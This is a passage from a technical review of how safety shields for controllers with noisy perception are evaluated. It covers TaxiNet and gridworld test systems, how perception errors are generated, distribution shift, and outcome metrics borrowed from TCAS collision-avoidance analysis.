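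The model also simplifies the aircraft's motion by leaving out speed and giving every command exactly one outcome. For example, an aircraft on the centreline that turns left moves to the state "left of centre, heading left". Another left turn from there exceeds the heading limit and ends the run. Of the 45 combinations of state and command, 14 lead immediately to failure, but every state has at least one safe command.

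The 2023 study examined how likely this aircraft was to fail under a fixed table of steering rules. Scarbro and Mangal kept the sixteen states and replaced the rules with a trained controller. Their test samples readings from probabilities based on the earlier counts, without running a camera or network.

TaxiNet therefore tests whether a shield can handle a noisy sensor when one wrong turn may be fatal. It is also small enough to check by hand, as the calculation above shows.

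### Gridworlds built for another purpose

Obstacle and Refuel belong to a family of grid puzzles that Junges and colleagues used to test how quickly their solver for winning regions could find safe policies when several states look alike. In their formal model, a given state always produces the same reading, so a reading can fail to tell states apart but is never wrong.

Carr and colleagues took six of these puzzles and used them to train shielded controllers. What the agent doesn't know differs from one to the next:

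- In Obstacle, the agent doesn't know its own position. It starts in one of several cells, and it sometimes moves two cells instead of one. It observes only whether it is on a trap, on the exit or on neither.
- In Refuel, a rover has to cross the grid past an obstacle on the diagonal, with noisy sensors for position and battery level.
- In Rocks, each of two rocks is either valuable or dangerous, and the agent must test a rock from a neighbouring cell to find out which.
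- In Evade, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. It sees only nearby cells, but it can give up a move to scan the whole grid.
- In Avoid, robots patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds, and the agent has to get past them to the opposite corner.
- In Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits.

Obstacle is the clearest test of memory. In its original form, every reading before the end of a run is the same, showing neither a trap nor an exit. A shield can therefore narrow down the agent's position only by combining these readings with the agent's moves. If a move would have taken the agent from cell A onto a trap, and the agent is not on a trap, it was not in A before the move. A shield without memory can't make this inference.

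Scarbro and Mangal added artificial noise to make the readings in Obstacle and Refuel unreliable. They also dropped the goals, which makes the puzzles easier in one respect. In Avoid, Carr and colleagues found that an unshielded learner moved to the left corner and stayed there, out of the robots' reach. It would have been a complete success on a test of survival, but its average reward was −100, compared with 991 for the best policy.

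In the 6 × 6 version of Obstacle, a shielded agent choosing actions at random needed about 47 steps on average to find the exit, while an unshielded one crashed after about 12. The 2026 version runs for 25 steps, which is long enough for an unshielded agent to crash but may be too short to show whether a shield lets the agent reach the exit.

### The change to Refuel

Scarbro and Mangal found that a trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly, so they removed the two signals that showed whether the rover had crashed and whether it had fuel left. The controller and the shield now have to infer the danger from earlier readings and actions.

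A change like this is useful because if a controller almost never fails, no shield can measurably improve its safety, and a comparison of shields will show only how often each one interferes. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also hides information to create a useful test. It calls a task "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. Its suite, POBAX, includes a version of the survival game Crafter with the player's inventory cropped out of the picture. The original game already hid part of the world, but cropping the inventory opened a measurable gap between agents that could see it and agents that had to remember it.

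The objection to this change is that it builds in the problem that history-tracking shields are designed to solve. A real rover may have an inaccurate fuel gauge, but it will rarely have none. Success on the modified Refuel would show that tracking helps when the critical quantities are hidden, but not how often they are hidden in practice. Making the gauge gradually less accurate would have been more informative, because it would show how inaccurate the gauge must be before tracking helps.

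Hiding the signals also removed the support shield from the comparison, because the modified Refuel had too many reachable supports for Scarbro and Mangal to compute it. For the unmodified puzzle, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* reports computing a support shield in 6 seconds with 270 states and in 816 seconds with 1,201. Some of this difference may come from the algorithms, since Scarbro and Mangal list the reachable supports one by one, which the solver of Junges and colleagues avoids.

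The paper's main method does badly on Refuel, so it would be unfair to conclude that the test was rigged. The envelope shield is too slow to run on Refuel at all. The current-reading shield, which has no memory, had the highest rate of safe completions, 97–98%, at its loosest threshold.

That result makes it doubtful that the change achieved its purpose. If only 2–3% of runs fail under such a permissive shield, the controller itself is probably still preventing most failures. It receives the last ten readings and actions, so it has a memory even when the shield doesn't. The rover also has no destination to reach, so it might survive well by staying close to a fuel station. Scarbro and Mangal's tables list only shielded runs. Running the controller alone on both versions would show how much room the change created for a shield to improve safety.

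### Choosing a set of test systems

A useful test system needs headroom, meaning a gap between how well the machine does with the true state and how well it does with the readings. Carr and colleagues measured something close to this by making their six puzzles fully observable. Even an unshielded learner then quickly found the best policy in all of them, but it struggled with the normal readings, so the difficulty lay mainly in the missing information.

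A task that leaves room for a better controller may leave little room for a better shield. In Evade, a random policy reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and a trained agent gained little from a shield. The shield often had nothing to block, and the actions it did block would rarely have led to a collision. All shields would score about the same on a suite of tasks like Evade.

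A shield that knows the true state sets an upper bound on performance that a shield working from readings may be unable to reach. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship, where a player who can see the enemy's ships will always beat one who can't, however good the second player's memory is. As a fairer upper bound, they use the average score of the best policy that works from the readings. Shield evaluations could do the same. On the taxiway, a shield with the true state would never fail, but some failures are unavoidable with TaxiNet's readings, and nobody has published how many. The problem has only sixteen states and twenty steps, so a standard planning algorithm should be able to estimate the number.

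Memory should also make a difference, and it should do so by supplying information that the latest reading lacks. Tao and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with some of their sensor data removed. In several cases, a network with memory and incomplete data did better than a memoryless network with complete data. Memory can't supply anything that the complete data lack, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as the type of network. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by using the same controller with every shield. On TaxiNet and Obstacle, shields that track a belief reach a higher best rate of safe completions than shields that use only the latest reading. By the same measure, tracking a belief makes no difference on CartPole and does worse on Refuel.

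CartPole's result was predictable. Tao and colleagues list noisy CartPole as a task where agents without memory already do well, and they warn that added noise may be a poor test of progress. CartPole still has some use as a check, because a shield that got stuck there would be blocking actions for no good reason, but it shouldn't count as a quarter of the evidence.

Tao and colleagues also want a suite to cover different kinds of missing information. The four systems from 2026 cover noisy measurements, an unknown position and hidden internal quantities. None includes another moving agent, the main danger for a car or a delivery robot. Evade, Avoid and Intercept each include one, so adding any of them would fill the largest gap.

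Only TaxiNet's perception error rates come from a network built for a real machine. Scarbro and Mangal trained the CartPole perception model themselves and specified the errors in the two gridworlds by hand. If a shield does well only on the gridworlds, its advantage may depend on the kind of errors they chose.

A gridworld with fewer states can take longer to shield. *Compositional shield synthesis* enlarged four of the gridworlds and timed the computation of a single support shield for each. Obstacle, with 257 states, took 6,314 seconds, while Evade, with 10,368 states, took 1,510. Obstacle is harder for its size because many of its states share a reading.

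The paper claims that splitting the grid among sub-shields works for environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier methods could handle, but its table supports a smaller factor:

| Puzzle | Largest model with a single shield | Largest model with the split method |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 | 401 |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 4,609 |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 49,235 |

These are increases of 1.6 to 5 times. Evade's increase might be larger, because the table doesn't give a total size for its biggest version. It lists 14,501 states for the sub-models, and there are sixteen of them. Even if all sixteen were that large and none overlapped, the total would be 22 times the size of the largest Evade model with a single shield.

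The 2026 systems are small by any of these standards. The envelope shield ran only on TaxiNet and Obstacle, models with at most 50 states.

Small models of continuous machines also leave out what happens within each state. If the three heading classes on the taxiway are equally wide, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline counts as heading straight. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, it can follow the command "straight" forever and stay on the centreline. A real aircraft holding that heading would leave the taxiway after about 45 metres.

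CartPole's model is even coarser, with a middle range for the pole's angle that is about 10 degrees wide. In the standard version of the task, the pole fails at 12 degrees from upright. A nearly vertical pole and one that leans by 5 degrees can be in the same state, although they need different corrections. The test can't show whether this matters, because it draws each next state from the 82-state model and never simulates the pole. Scarbro and Mangal say that their guarantees apply only to the finite models, and that a continuous machine would need a separate bound on the error from dividing it into states. An evaluator could get some of the same information with less work by running the finished shield on the continuous simulation and counting how many more runs fail than in the finite model.

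## How are perception errors produced in a test?

A test needs many wrong readings and a record of the true state behind each one. Evaluators produce these errors artificially because collecting enough of them on real aircraft would mean repeated crashes. Most draw the errors from a table of error rates. Others set the rates by hand, or run the perception network during the test on stored or computer-generated images.

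### Counting a network's confusions

The standard shortcut is to draw readings from a table of how often the network gave each reading for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues introduced this for TaxiNet in 2023, building on their earlier DEEPDECS project. At each step, the model takes the row of the position table that matches the aircraft's true position and picks a position reading with the probabilities in that row. For an aircraft at the far right, the reading is "far right" with probability 35.6%, "right" with 40.4% and "centre" with 24.0%. The model picks a heading reading from the heading table in the same way.

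This takes very little computation. The size of the tables depends only on the number of classes, not on the size of the network. PRISM, which calculates failure probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse thirty steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues built a second model with a run-time guard that rejects suspicious pictures. Using 5,554 separate pictures, they looked for patterns of activity inside the network that went with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When a new picture produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 test pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard, and the network did somewhat better on those:

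| | All pictures | Pictures that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |

The guarded aircraft was less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But an aircraft at the far right and heading right is still in danger. Its chance of reading both its position and heading correctly rises only from 18% to 27%.

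Both figures treat position errors and heading errors as independent, but glare could easily cause both at once. Without that assumption, the 18% could be anything from 0% to 36%. A single table for position and heading together would remove the need for this assumption, as Păsăreanu and colleagues point out, but it would divide the same pictures among many more entries.

### Noise by hand, stored pictures and rendered scenes

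Obstacle and Refuel had no network whose mistakes could be counted, so Scarbro and Mangal specified which reading each state should give and then chose an amount of noise, which turned each probability into an interval. This method lets evaluators make perception as bad as they want. But the width of the intervals depends on the noise they choose, so a good result shows only that the shield can handle that noise.

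A table also supplies only a label, but the conformal shield needs a set of possible states for each picture. To include this shield, Scarbro and Mangal went back to the simulated taxiing pictures from the 2025 conformal study, where each picture has a true state, a label from the network and a prediction set. Their test draws a label for the true state, then draws one of the prediction sets that occurred with that state and label. The belief-based shields receive the label and the conformal shield receives the set, so both kinds are tested on the same perception error.

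Another option is to store the pictures themselves. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, tested an unshielded planner that chooses actions from a belief. At each step, their test draws a picture that matches the true state and passes on the probabilities that an image classifier assigns to it. This preserves how confident the classifier is when it is wrong, which a table of labels loses.

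The most complete method is to render a new image at every step from the machine's current position. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* for a car with automatic emergency braking. In the driving simulator CARLA, the car used the object detector YOLO11 to detect a parked Toyota Prius and could brake only when the Prius was detected.

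Cleaveland and colleagues also built a table for the same detector, so they could compare the table with the detector it replaces. They had the simulated car approach the Prius 500 times at a steady 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 images. They then divided the distance to the Prius into bands and counted the detections in each. Finally, they ran 500 braking tests in which the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and it crashed in 330 of them.

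The plain table failed this check because the range of safety probabilities calculated from it excluded the true probability at every band width. Adding confidence intervals to the detection rates fixed this only for narrow bands. The range included the true probability at every width only after Cleaveland and colleagues widened the intervals further to allow for how detection changes within a band. The test covered one braking system and no shield, but the result is a direct warning about tests that draw errors from plain counts and about shields that use such counts for their beliefs.

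### Random tables and adversarial tables

Scarbro and Mangal give each reading a range of probabilities, so they have to choose specific values before a run can start. They do this in two ways.

In the random regime, which they call "uniform", each run draws a new table from within the intervals and keeps it until the end. In the adversarial regime, an optimiser searches beforehand for one table that makes the system fail as often as possible, and every run uses that table. The optimiser uses the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated sampling:

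1. Draw 10 candidate tables from a bell-shaped distribution, adjusted so that every entry stays inside its interval and every row sums to one.
2. Simulate 5 runs with each candidate and count the failures.
3. Move the distribution towards the candidates that failed most.
4. Repeat, for 10 iterations in all.

This search is very small, with 500 runs to tune 256 numbers for TaxiNet or nearly 10,000 numbers for Refuel. (CartPole gets 8 candidates and 8 iterations.) Five runs are also too few to estimate a table's failure rate well. Suppose all ten candidates had the same true failure rate of 40%. The chance that at least one of them failed in four or more of its five runs would still be 60%, and the optimiser would move towards that candidate even though its true failure rate was no higher. Distinguishing a table with a 40% failure rate from one with a 50% rate takes nearly 400 runs of each.

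The results for the envelope shield on TaxiNet suggest that the search didn't find much. These are the shares of runs that failed, with 200 runs behind each figure:

| Threshold | Random tables | Adversarial table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 43.5% | 35.0% |
| 0.90 | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| 0.95 | 34.0% | 27.0% |

The adversarial table caused fewer failures than random tables at two of the three thresholds, even though the worst table in a set can't be less harmful than the average one. Over all three thresholds, 206 of 600 runs failed with random tables and 191 of 600 with the adversarial one. The adversarial table didn't make the shield get stuck instead, since the numbers of stuck runs were similar, at 120 and 128. On Obstacle, the adversarial table caused slightly more failures than random tables, 73 in 600 runs against 60, but a gap of that size could be chance.

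So the adversarial figures are best treated as a second set of ordinary results, not as a measure of how badly the shields could do within the intervals. Running the winning table a few hundred times before using it would have shown whether it was worse than a random one, and if it wasn't, the search could have been repeated. An evaluator could also build a harmful table by hand, raising the probabilities of the most dangerous misreadings, such as a right heading read as left, as far as their intervals allow.

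Scarbro and Mangal optimised the table against the envelope shield wherever that shield could run, and reused it for the other shields. With a strong optimiser, this would be unfair to the envelope shield, because the table would target its weak points and the other shields' adversarial failure rates would be too low. Their optimiser is so weak that the bias is probably small. A fair comparison would run a separate search for each shield at each threshold.

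They also decided against an adversary that changes the table at every step, because they thought it would make the envelope shield, which already guards against such changes, look too good. That is reasonable, but it puts the envelope shield at a disadvantage. The shield blocks some actions because the error rates might change during a run, and in these tests they never do.

Both regimes also stay inside the intervals used to build the envelope shield, so the shield's main assumption about perception holds in every run.

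### Errors that last longer than one picture

Once the table for a run is set, each reading is drawn from it independently. Real errors often persist across several readings. Păsăreanu and colleagues list lighting, weather and temporary sensor failures among the reasons one position can produce many different pictures, and these are unlikely to change from one picture to the next.

Suppose a network is wrong 20% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets three pictures in a row wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If errors persist from one picture to the next, the probability can be as high as 20%. Accuracy is 80% either way, so a confusion table can't distinguish the two cases.

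The model of the run-time guard assumes that each new picture passes with probability 82.1%, whatever happened to the last one, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too, so the real probability could be much higher.

Persistent errors are worse than independent ones for a shield with memory, because it counts each repeated reading as new evidence. If two states are equally likely at first, the system stays where it is, and the network is right 80% of the time, each reading multiplies the odds of the state it indicates by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three identical readings multiply the odds by 64, so the shield's belief in that state rises to 64/65, or 98.5%, even if all three readings are wrong.

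The next table shows the results for three shields in this example. The envelope shield is given only a range for the network's accuracy, 70% to 90%. The last column shows the true probability that the readings are right if errors persist completely, in which case the second and third pictures add no information.

| Identical readings | Current-reading | Single-belief | Envelope, worst case | True probability |
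|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 98.5% | 92.7% | 80% |

If an action is safe only in the indicated state and the threshold is 0.9, the current-reading shield correctly never allows it. The single-belief shield allows it after two pictures and the envelope shield after three, and both will be wrong in one case out of five. The envelope shield's intervals delay the mistake by one picture but don't prevent it, because they cover uncertainty about the error rate at each step. When an error persists, the error rate at the next step is 100%, far outside any interval calculated from overall counts.

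Independent draws therefore make shields with memory, and other methods that track a belief, look better than they are. In one of the test systems of Schäfers and colleagues, where an agent recognises its position from photographs of flowers, a planner with memory scored 56.6 and one that used only the latest picture scored 45.1. Perfect perception would have given 57.8. The test draws a new photograph at each step, so a mistake rarely lasts into the next step. The advantage of memory would probably shrink if the test kept showing the same bad photograph.

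Drawing errors independently at each step can make a test too harsh for a shield without memory. With an error rate of 20%, nearly 99% of twenty-step runs contain at least one wrong reading if errors are independent, but only 20% do if each error lasts for the whole run. When one wrong turn is enough to cause a failure, as at the edge of the taxiway, spreading the errors over more runs can produce more failures.

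A test could add persistence with one more parameter, ρ. At each step, the simulation would keep the previous picture's outcome, right or wrong, with probability ρ and draw a new outcome otherwise. With ρ = 0.5, the error rate is still 20%, but the probability of three errors in a row rises to 7.2%. Repeating a comparison at several values of ρ would show how persistent errors must be before memory becomes a disadvantage.

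### Two kinds of distribution shift

A shield's data come from one situation and its readings from another. Researchers call the difference distribution shift, and Scarbro and Mangal separate two kinds. In the first, a new controller takes the machine to different states, while the probability of each reading in a given state remains the same. In the second, which they call deployment shift, those probabilities change, for example because it starts to rain. The shields differ in which kind they can tolerate:

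| Shield | Controller visits different states | Reading probabilities change |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reading | table still correct, but its uniform prior may fit worse | table wrong |
| Single-belief | table still correct | table wrong, and the error can build up |
| Envelope | intervals still correct | covered only inside the intervals |
| Sampled-belief | intervals still correct | covered only inside the intervals, and it may miss the worst case |
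| Support | no effect | no effect unless an "impossible" reading occurs |
| Conformal | coverage can fall | coverage can fall |

The conformal shield is vulnerable to both because its guarantee requires calibration pictures and later pictures to be interchangeable.

Scarbro and Mangal count both the sampling error in a finite set of pictures and real changes in the world as deployment shift. It would be better to separate them, because more data reduces only the sampling error. TaxiNet recognised the far-right position in 224 of 629 pictures, and a 95% confidence interval for that rate extends about four percentage points either way. With a hundred times as many pictures from the same days, the interval would extend less than half a point either way, which would leave almost no margin for a change in the rate caused by rain.

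The first column of the table also depends on the states being detailed enough. Cleaveland and colleagues ran a version of their braking test with an artificial detector, whose chance of detecting an obstacle x metres away was 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). This is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Suppose a model treats all distances from 30 to 40 metres as one state. A car that crosses this band at a steady speed will detect the obstacle in about half its pictures, while a car that spends most of its time near the 40-metre end will detect it in closer to 38%. The reading probability for that state therefore changes even though the detector is the same, so a new controller can cause both kinds of shift at once.

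This may be part of what went wrong with the plain table in CARLA, which was built from a car driving at a steady 6 metres per second but was used to predict the behaviour of one braking from 20. A shortage of pictures is very unlikely to be the reason. With bands 5 metres wide, each band would hold about 4,300 pictures, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 1.5 points if the pictures were independent. They were not quite independent, because each approach supplied about 360 of them.

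On the taxiway, a controller that keeps the aircraft close to the boundary between two position classes could get more misreadings than one that keeps it in the middle of a class.

Schäfers and colleagues come closest to testing changed reading probabilities. Their classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on clean pictures. They added random black and white dots until accuracy fell to about 40%, a far larger change than any confidence interval would cover, and mixed these noisy pictures in at different rates. The planner with memory still performed well in most of their systems. It did worse at a simulated road junction, where the classifier was often confidently wrong about noisy pictures of traffic lights, so checking its uncertainty couldn't catch those errors. The shift was new to the classifier, which hadn't trained on noisy pictures, but not to the planner, which had prepared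 with the same share of them as it met in the test.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address the same problem through proof in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. Their safety guarantee adapts when test conditions differ from the original data. None of these three studies evaluates a shield. Scarbro and Mangal don't test either kind of shift, and say their comparison with the conformal shield assumes no shift.

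Watson and colleagues already have separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark pictures. An evaluator could run such a test by building every shield from the bright table and drawing the readings from the dark one. To test the other kind of shift, the evaluator would only need to replace the controller with one that drives closer to the edge, leaving the shields unchanged.

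## What should be measured?

Scarbro and Mangal sort each rollout (one simulated run of the machine with its controller and shield) into one of three outcomes. A rollout fails if it reaches an unsafe state, gets stuck if the shield blocks every action, and is a safe completion if neither happens before the last step. The three rates add up to 100%.

Any one of these rates can mislead. A shield can avoid all failures by blocking everything, or avoid getting stuck by allowing everything. The safe-completion rate avoids both problems, but it treats getting stuck as equal to failing. On the simulated taxiing pictures from 2025, the conformal shield at κ = 0.95 completed 25% of its runs safely, and the envelope shield at β = 0.9 completed 22%. But the conformal shield failed in all of its other runs (75%), while the envelope shield failed in only 32% and got stuck in 46%.

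### How stopping hides danger

A run that has stopped can no longer fail. Suppose each executed action has probability f of causing a failure and probability g of leading to a reading at which the shield blocks everything. The run continues with probability 1 − f − g. To fail at step k, it must first get through k − 1 steps, so the probability of failing at exactly that step is f · (1 − f − g)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding this up over n steps gives

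P(fail within n steps) = f / (f + g) · [1 − (1 − f − g)ⁿ]

If f is 2% and the shield never gets stuck, 33% of twenty-step runs fail. If g rises to 20%, 9% fail, 90% get stuck and fewer than 1% finish. Each executed action is as dangerous as before, but the failure rate drops by almost three quarters because runs average 4.5 actions instead of 16.6.

A useful supplement is the number of failures per executed action, which is 2% in both cases. Scarbro and Mangal don't publish the number of executed actions, but their outcome rates give a rough estimate if f and g stay constant during a run. With F, K and S for the shares of runs that fail, get stuck and finish safely, the formula becomes

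f = F / (F + K) · (1 − S^(1/n))

These are the results for the three shields that track beliefs, with random tables and each shield at the threshold where it failed least:

| System and shield | Failed | Stuck | Estimated failures per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, single-belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| TaxiNet, sampled-belief | 26.5% | 26.5% | 1.9% |
| TaxiNet, envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
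| Obstacle, single-belief | 16.0% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| Obstacle, sampled-belief | 8.5% | 86.0% | 1.0% |
| Obstacle, envelope | 5.5% | 80.5% | 0.5% |

On Obstacle, the sampled-belief shield fails in about half as many runs as the single-belief shield, but its failure rate per action is nearly the same, so almost all of its advantage comes from stopping sooner. The envelope shield still has an advantage per action on both systems, although on Obstacle it shrinks from a factor of 2.9 to about 2.2.

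Failures per action can also make a shield that stops early look safer than it is, because the first steps of a run are often the easiest. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight, can't fail on its first action. An evaluator can correct for this by reporting, at each step, the share of runs still going that fail.

### What "stuck" means outside the simulation

The same stuck rate could mean a delay for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop and wait, but a crash for an aircraft in flight. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky. They consider it reasonable to assume that a system will abort or return to manual control if it can.

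The total failure rate also depends on how often this fallback action fails. If it fails with probability r, the total is F + r·K, or 9% + r · 90% in the example above. The failure rate without a shield is 33%, so the shield helps only if the fallback fails less than 27% of the time.

The fallback can also change which shield is best. On TaxiNet at β = 0.9, the envelope shield fails in 25.5% of runs and gets stuck in 21.5%, while the single-belief shield fails in 36% and gets stuck in 1%. The envelope shield has the lower total failure rate if the fallback fails less than 51% of the time. Halting on a taxiway should easily meet that condition. Continuing straight ahead, another fallback that Scarbro and colleagues mention, might not, because an aircraft at the far right and heading right would leave the taxiway 95% of the time.

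The effect of taking another picture is harder to judge. At β = 0.95, the current-reading shield blocks every action after about a quarter of its readings on the centreline. If errors were independent, the probability of four such readings in a row would be only 0.4%, so a few retries would remove most of this shield's 91.5% stuck rate. But more runs would probably fail, because they would last longer and a shield without memory would discard the evidence from the readings that had blocked it. An evaluator can measure both effects by simulating the chosen fallback and continuing each run to the end.

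### How often the shield interferes

The override rate is the share of the controller's proposals that the shield blocks. It measures how much control the shield takes away, but not whether the blocks were necessary. A simulation records the true state, so an evaluator can check every proposal against the perfect-perception shield Ω and calculate two error rates:

- The missed-danger rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the shield allows.
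- The needless-block rate is the share of safe proposals that it blocks.

Both the needless-block rate and the missed-danger rate are needed. With the rule-based taxiway controller, the lookup shield never overrides anything, so its needless-block rate is 0% but its missed-danger rate is 100%. Scarbro and Mangal's tables give neither rate, so they don't show how many of the envelope shield's extra blocks were necessary.

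A needless block can also cause a failure. For example, an aircraft may be at the far right of the taxiway and heading right when the controller correctly proposes "left" from its memory of earlier readings. If a misread heading leads the shield to block "left", the aircraft may leave the taxiway, though it would probably have stayed on without the shield. The overall failure rate includes such cases but doesn't separate them from failures that the shield didn't cause but failed to prevent.

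### How aviation measures the harm a safety system causes

Aviation engineers have measured this kind of harm for years. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Like a shield, it overrides someone else's plan based on imperfect measurements, such as altitudes that other aircraft report only in steps of 25 or 100 feet.

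Tests of TCAS count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, use these to calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near-collision in an encounter, with TCAS) / P(near-collision in an encounter, without TCAS)

A ratio of 0 means that TCAS prevents every near-collision, and a ratio above 1 means that it does more harm than good.

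The simulation runs each encounter with and without TCAS. A near-collision that happens only without TCAS is resolved, one that happens both times is unresolved, and one that happens only with TCAS is induced. Dividing the unresolved and induced probabilities by the probability without TCAS splits the risk ratio into two parts. Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters from a model based on US radar data. With version 7.1 on both aircraft, they found:

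| Pilots' response | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

When one pilot ignores the advice, the unresolved part grows about fourfold and the induced part about fourteenfold. TCAS still prevents most near-collisions, but it causes nearly half of those that remain. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits the risk ratio in the same way. It treats some induced cases as normal, but a large number as a sign that the avoidance logic may be creating a hazard.

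A second intruder can have a similar effect. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) added a third aircraft to simulated encounters. Resolved near-collisions fell only slightly, from 39,711 to 39,327, but induced near-collisions rose from 203 to 1,055. In one encounter, TCAS guided its aircraft safely past the first intruder and into a near-collision with the second.

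The risk ratio also depends on the traffic in the test. The ratio when one pilot ignored TCAS was 20.2% with a model of European encounters, instead of 9.61%. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to European aircraft climbing and descending more often during encounters, which makes their altitude harder to track.

A shield evaluation could borrow this method by running each simulation twice, with and without the shield, using the same random numbers for the machine's motion and the perception errors. Because a shield can get stuck, there are six possible results:

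| | Shielded run fails | Shielded run gets stuck | Shielded run completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unshielded run fails** | unresolved failure | useful stop | resolved failure |
| **Unshielded run completes** | induced failure | needless stop | no harm done |

The two runs diverge after the first override, so the split between these categories depends partly on how the simulation assigns its random numbers. The overall risk ratio doesn't have this problem.

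Aviation tests also count interference separately from safety. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. It also lists reversals, where the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, or vice versa. A shield that forces an aircraft left and then right would have the same fault.

A system can issue fewer alerts without being less safe. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares TCAS 7.1 with a newer system, ACAS Xa. When pilots followed the advice, ACAS Xa provided a 16–24% greater safety benefit while issuing about 60% fewer advisories. It issued an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS, but EUROCONTROL found that this did not reduce safety. A test that scored only the share of close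 encounters with an alert would have ranked TCAS higher, although it was the less safe system.

### Task reward and computing time

A shield can also keep a machine safe by preventing it from doing its job. Task reward measures whether the machine still does useful work. In the Avoid puzzle, for example, an agent that hid in a corner survived but scored badly. Evaluators should report task reward alongside the outcome rates, because readers can't tell from a single total how heavily each outcome counts. Under the reward that Scarbro and Mangal used to train their controller, a safe twenty-step run earns 12 points, an immediate failure loses 10 and an immediate stop would earn nothing. Compared with the safe run, a stop would therefore be 55% as bad as a failure. With that weighting, the envelope and single-belief shields would score about equally on TaxiNet at β = 0.9.

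Computing time determines whether a shield can run at all. On TaxiNet, one decision took on average:

- 9.4 microseconds for the single-belief shield
- 21.2 milliseconds for the sampled-belief shield
- 83.1 milliseconds for the envelope shield, almost 9,000 times as long as the single-belief shield

These times cover updating the belief and checking the actions, but not running the controller or any perception network. They were measured on a server processor, which is probably faster than a small aircraft computer. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, so the envelope shield would be too slow even on the server. The sampled-belief shield would be fast enough on TaxiNet, but it took 383.9 milliseconds on Refuel.

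The published times are averages, but a real-time system has to allow for its slowest decisions. If the shield hasn't finished when the machine has to act, the machine needs a fallback, just as it does when the shield gets stuck. An evaluator could therefore set a time limit in the simulation and count late decisions as stuck.

### Simulation or exact calculation

Scarbro and Mangal estimated each outcome rate from 200 simulated runs. With that many runs, a measured rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Narrowing its 95% confidence interval to ±1 percentage point would take about 7,200 runs.

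In 2025, Scarbro and colleagues avoided sampling error by using probabilistic model checking. They gave the program PRISM a complete model of the aircraft, its perception errors and the shield. PRISM calculated the exact probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing a run in that model, for every run length from 1 to 30 steps. Even at 30 steps, a calculation took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds.

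PRISM can also search for the worst controller that the shield permits. Scarbro and colleagues calculated this worst case, along with results for a controller that chooses randomly among the allowed actions and one that always takes the safest action. The worst-case rates for failing and for getting stuck should be read separately, because they generally come from different controllers and can add up to more than 100%.

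Exact calculation works only if the number of possible situations is manageable. It suits the conformal shield, whose decision depends only on the current prediction set. But the trained controller from 2026 uses the last ten readings and actions. With TaxiNet's 16 possible readings and three possible actions, there are 48¹⁰ possible histories, or about 65 million billion. A simulation only has to handle the histories that occur in its runs.

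Exact results also depend on the accuracy of the model. If the table of perception errors is wrong, PRISM calculates exact results for a system that differs from the real one, as happened with the plain table in the braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues. A simulation that draws readings from the same table has the same problem, so agreement between the two methods is evidence that the software works, but not that the table is right.

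Model checking has its greatest advantage over simulation when failures are rare. If a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, an ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate it, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* points out. Aviation engineers reduce this number by importance sampling: they simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each one less weight in the result. The cross-entropy method, which Scarbro and Mangal used to search for harmful perception tables, can help choose which encounters to simulate. Their shields fail far too often to need importance sampling, but a shield good enough for a real aircraft would need it.

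### Why a curve says more than a point

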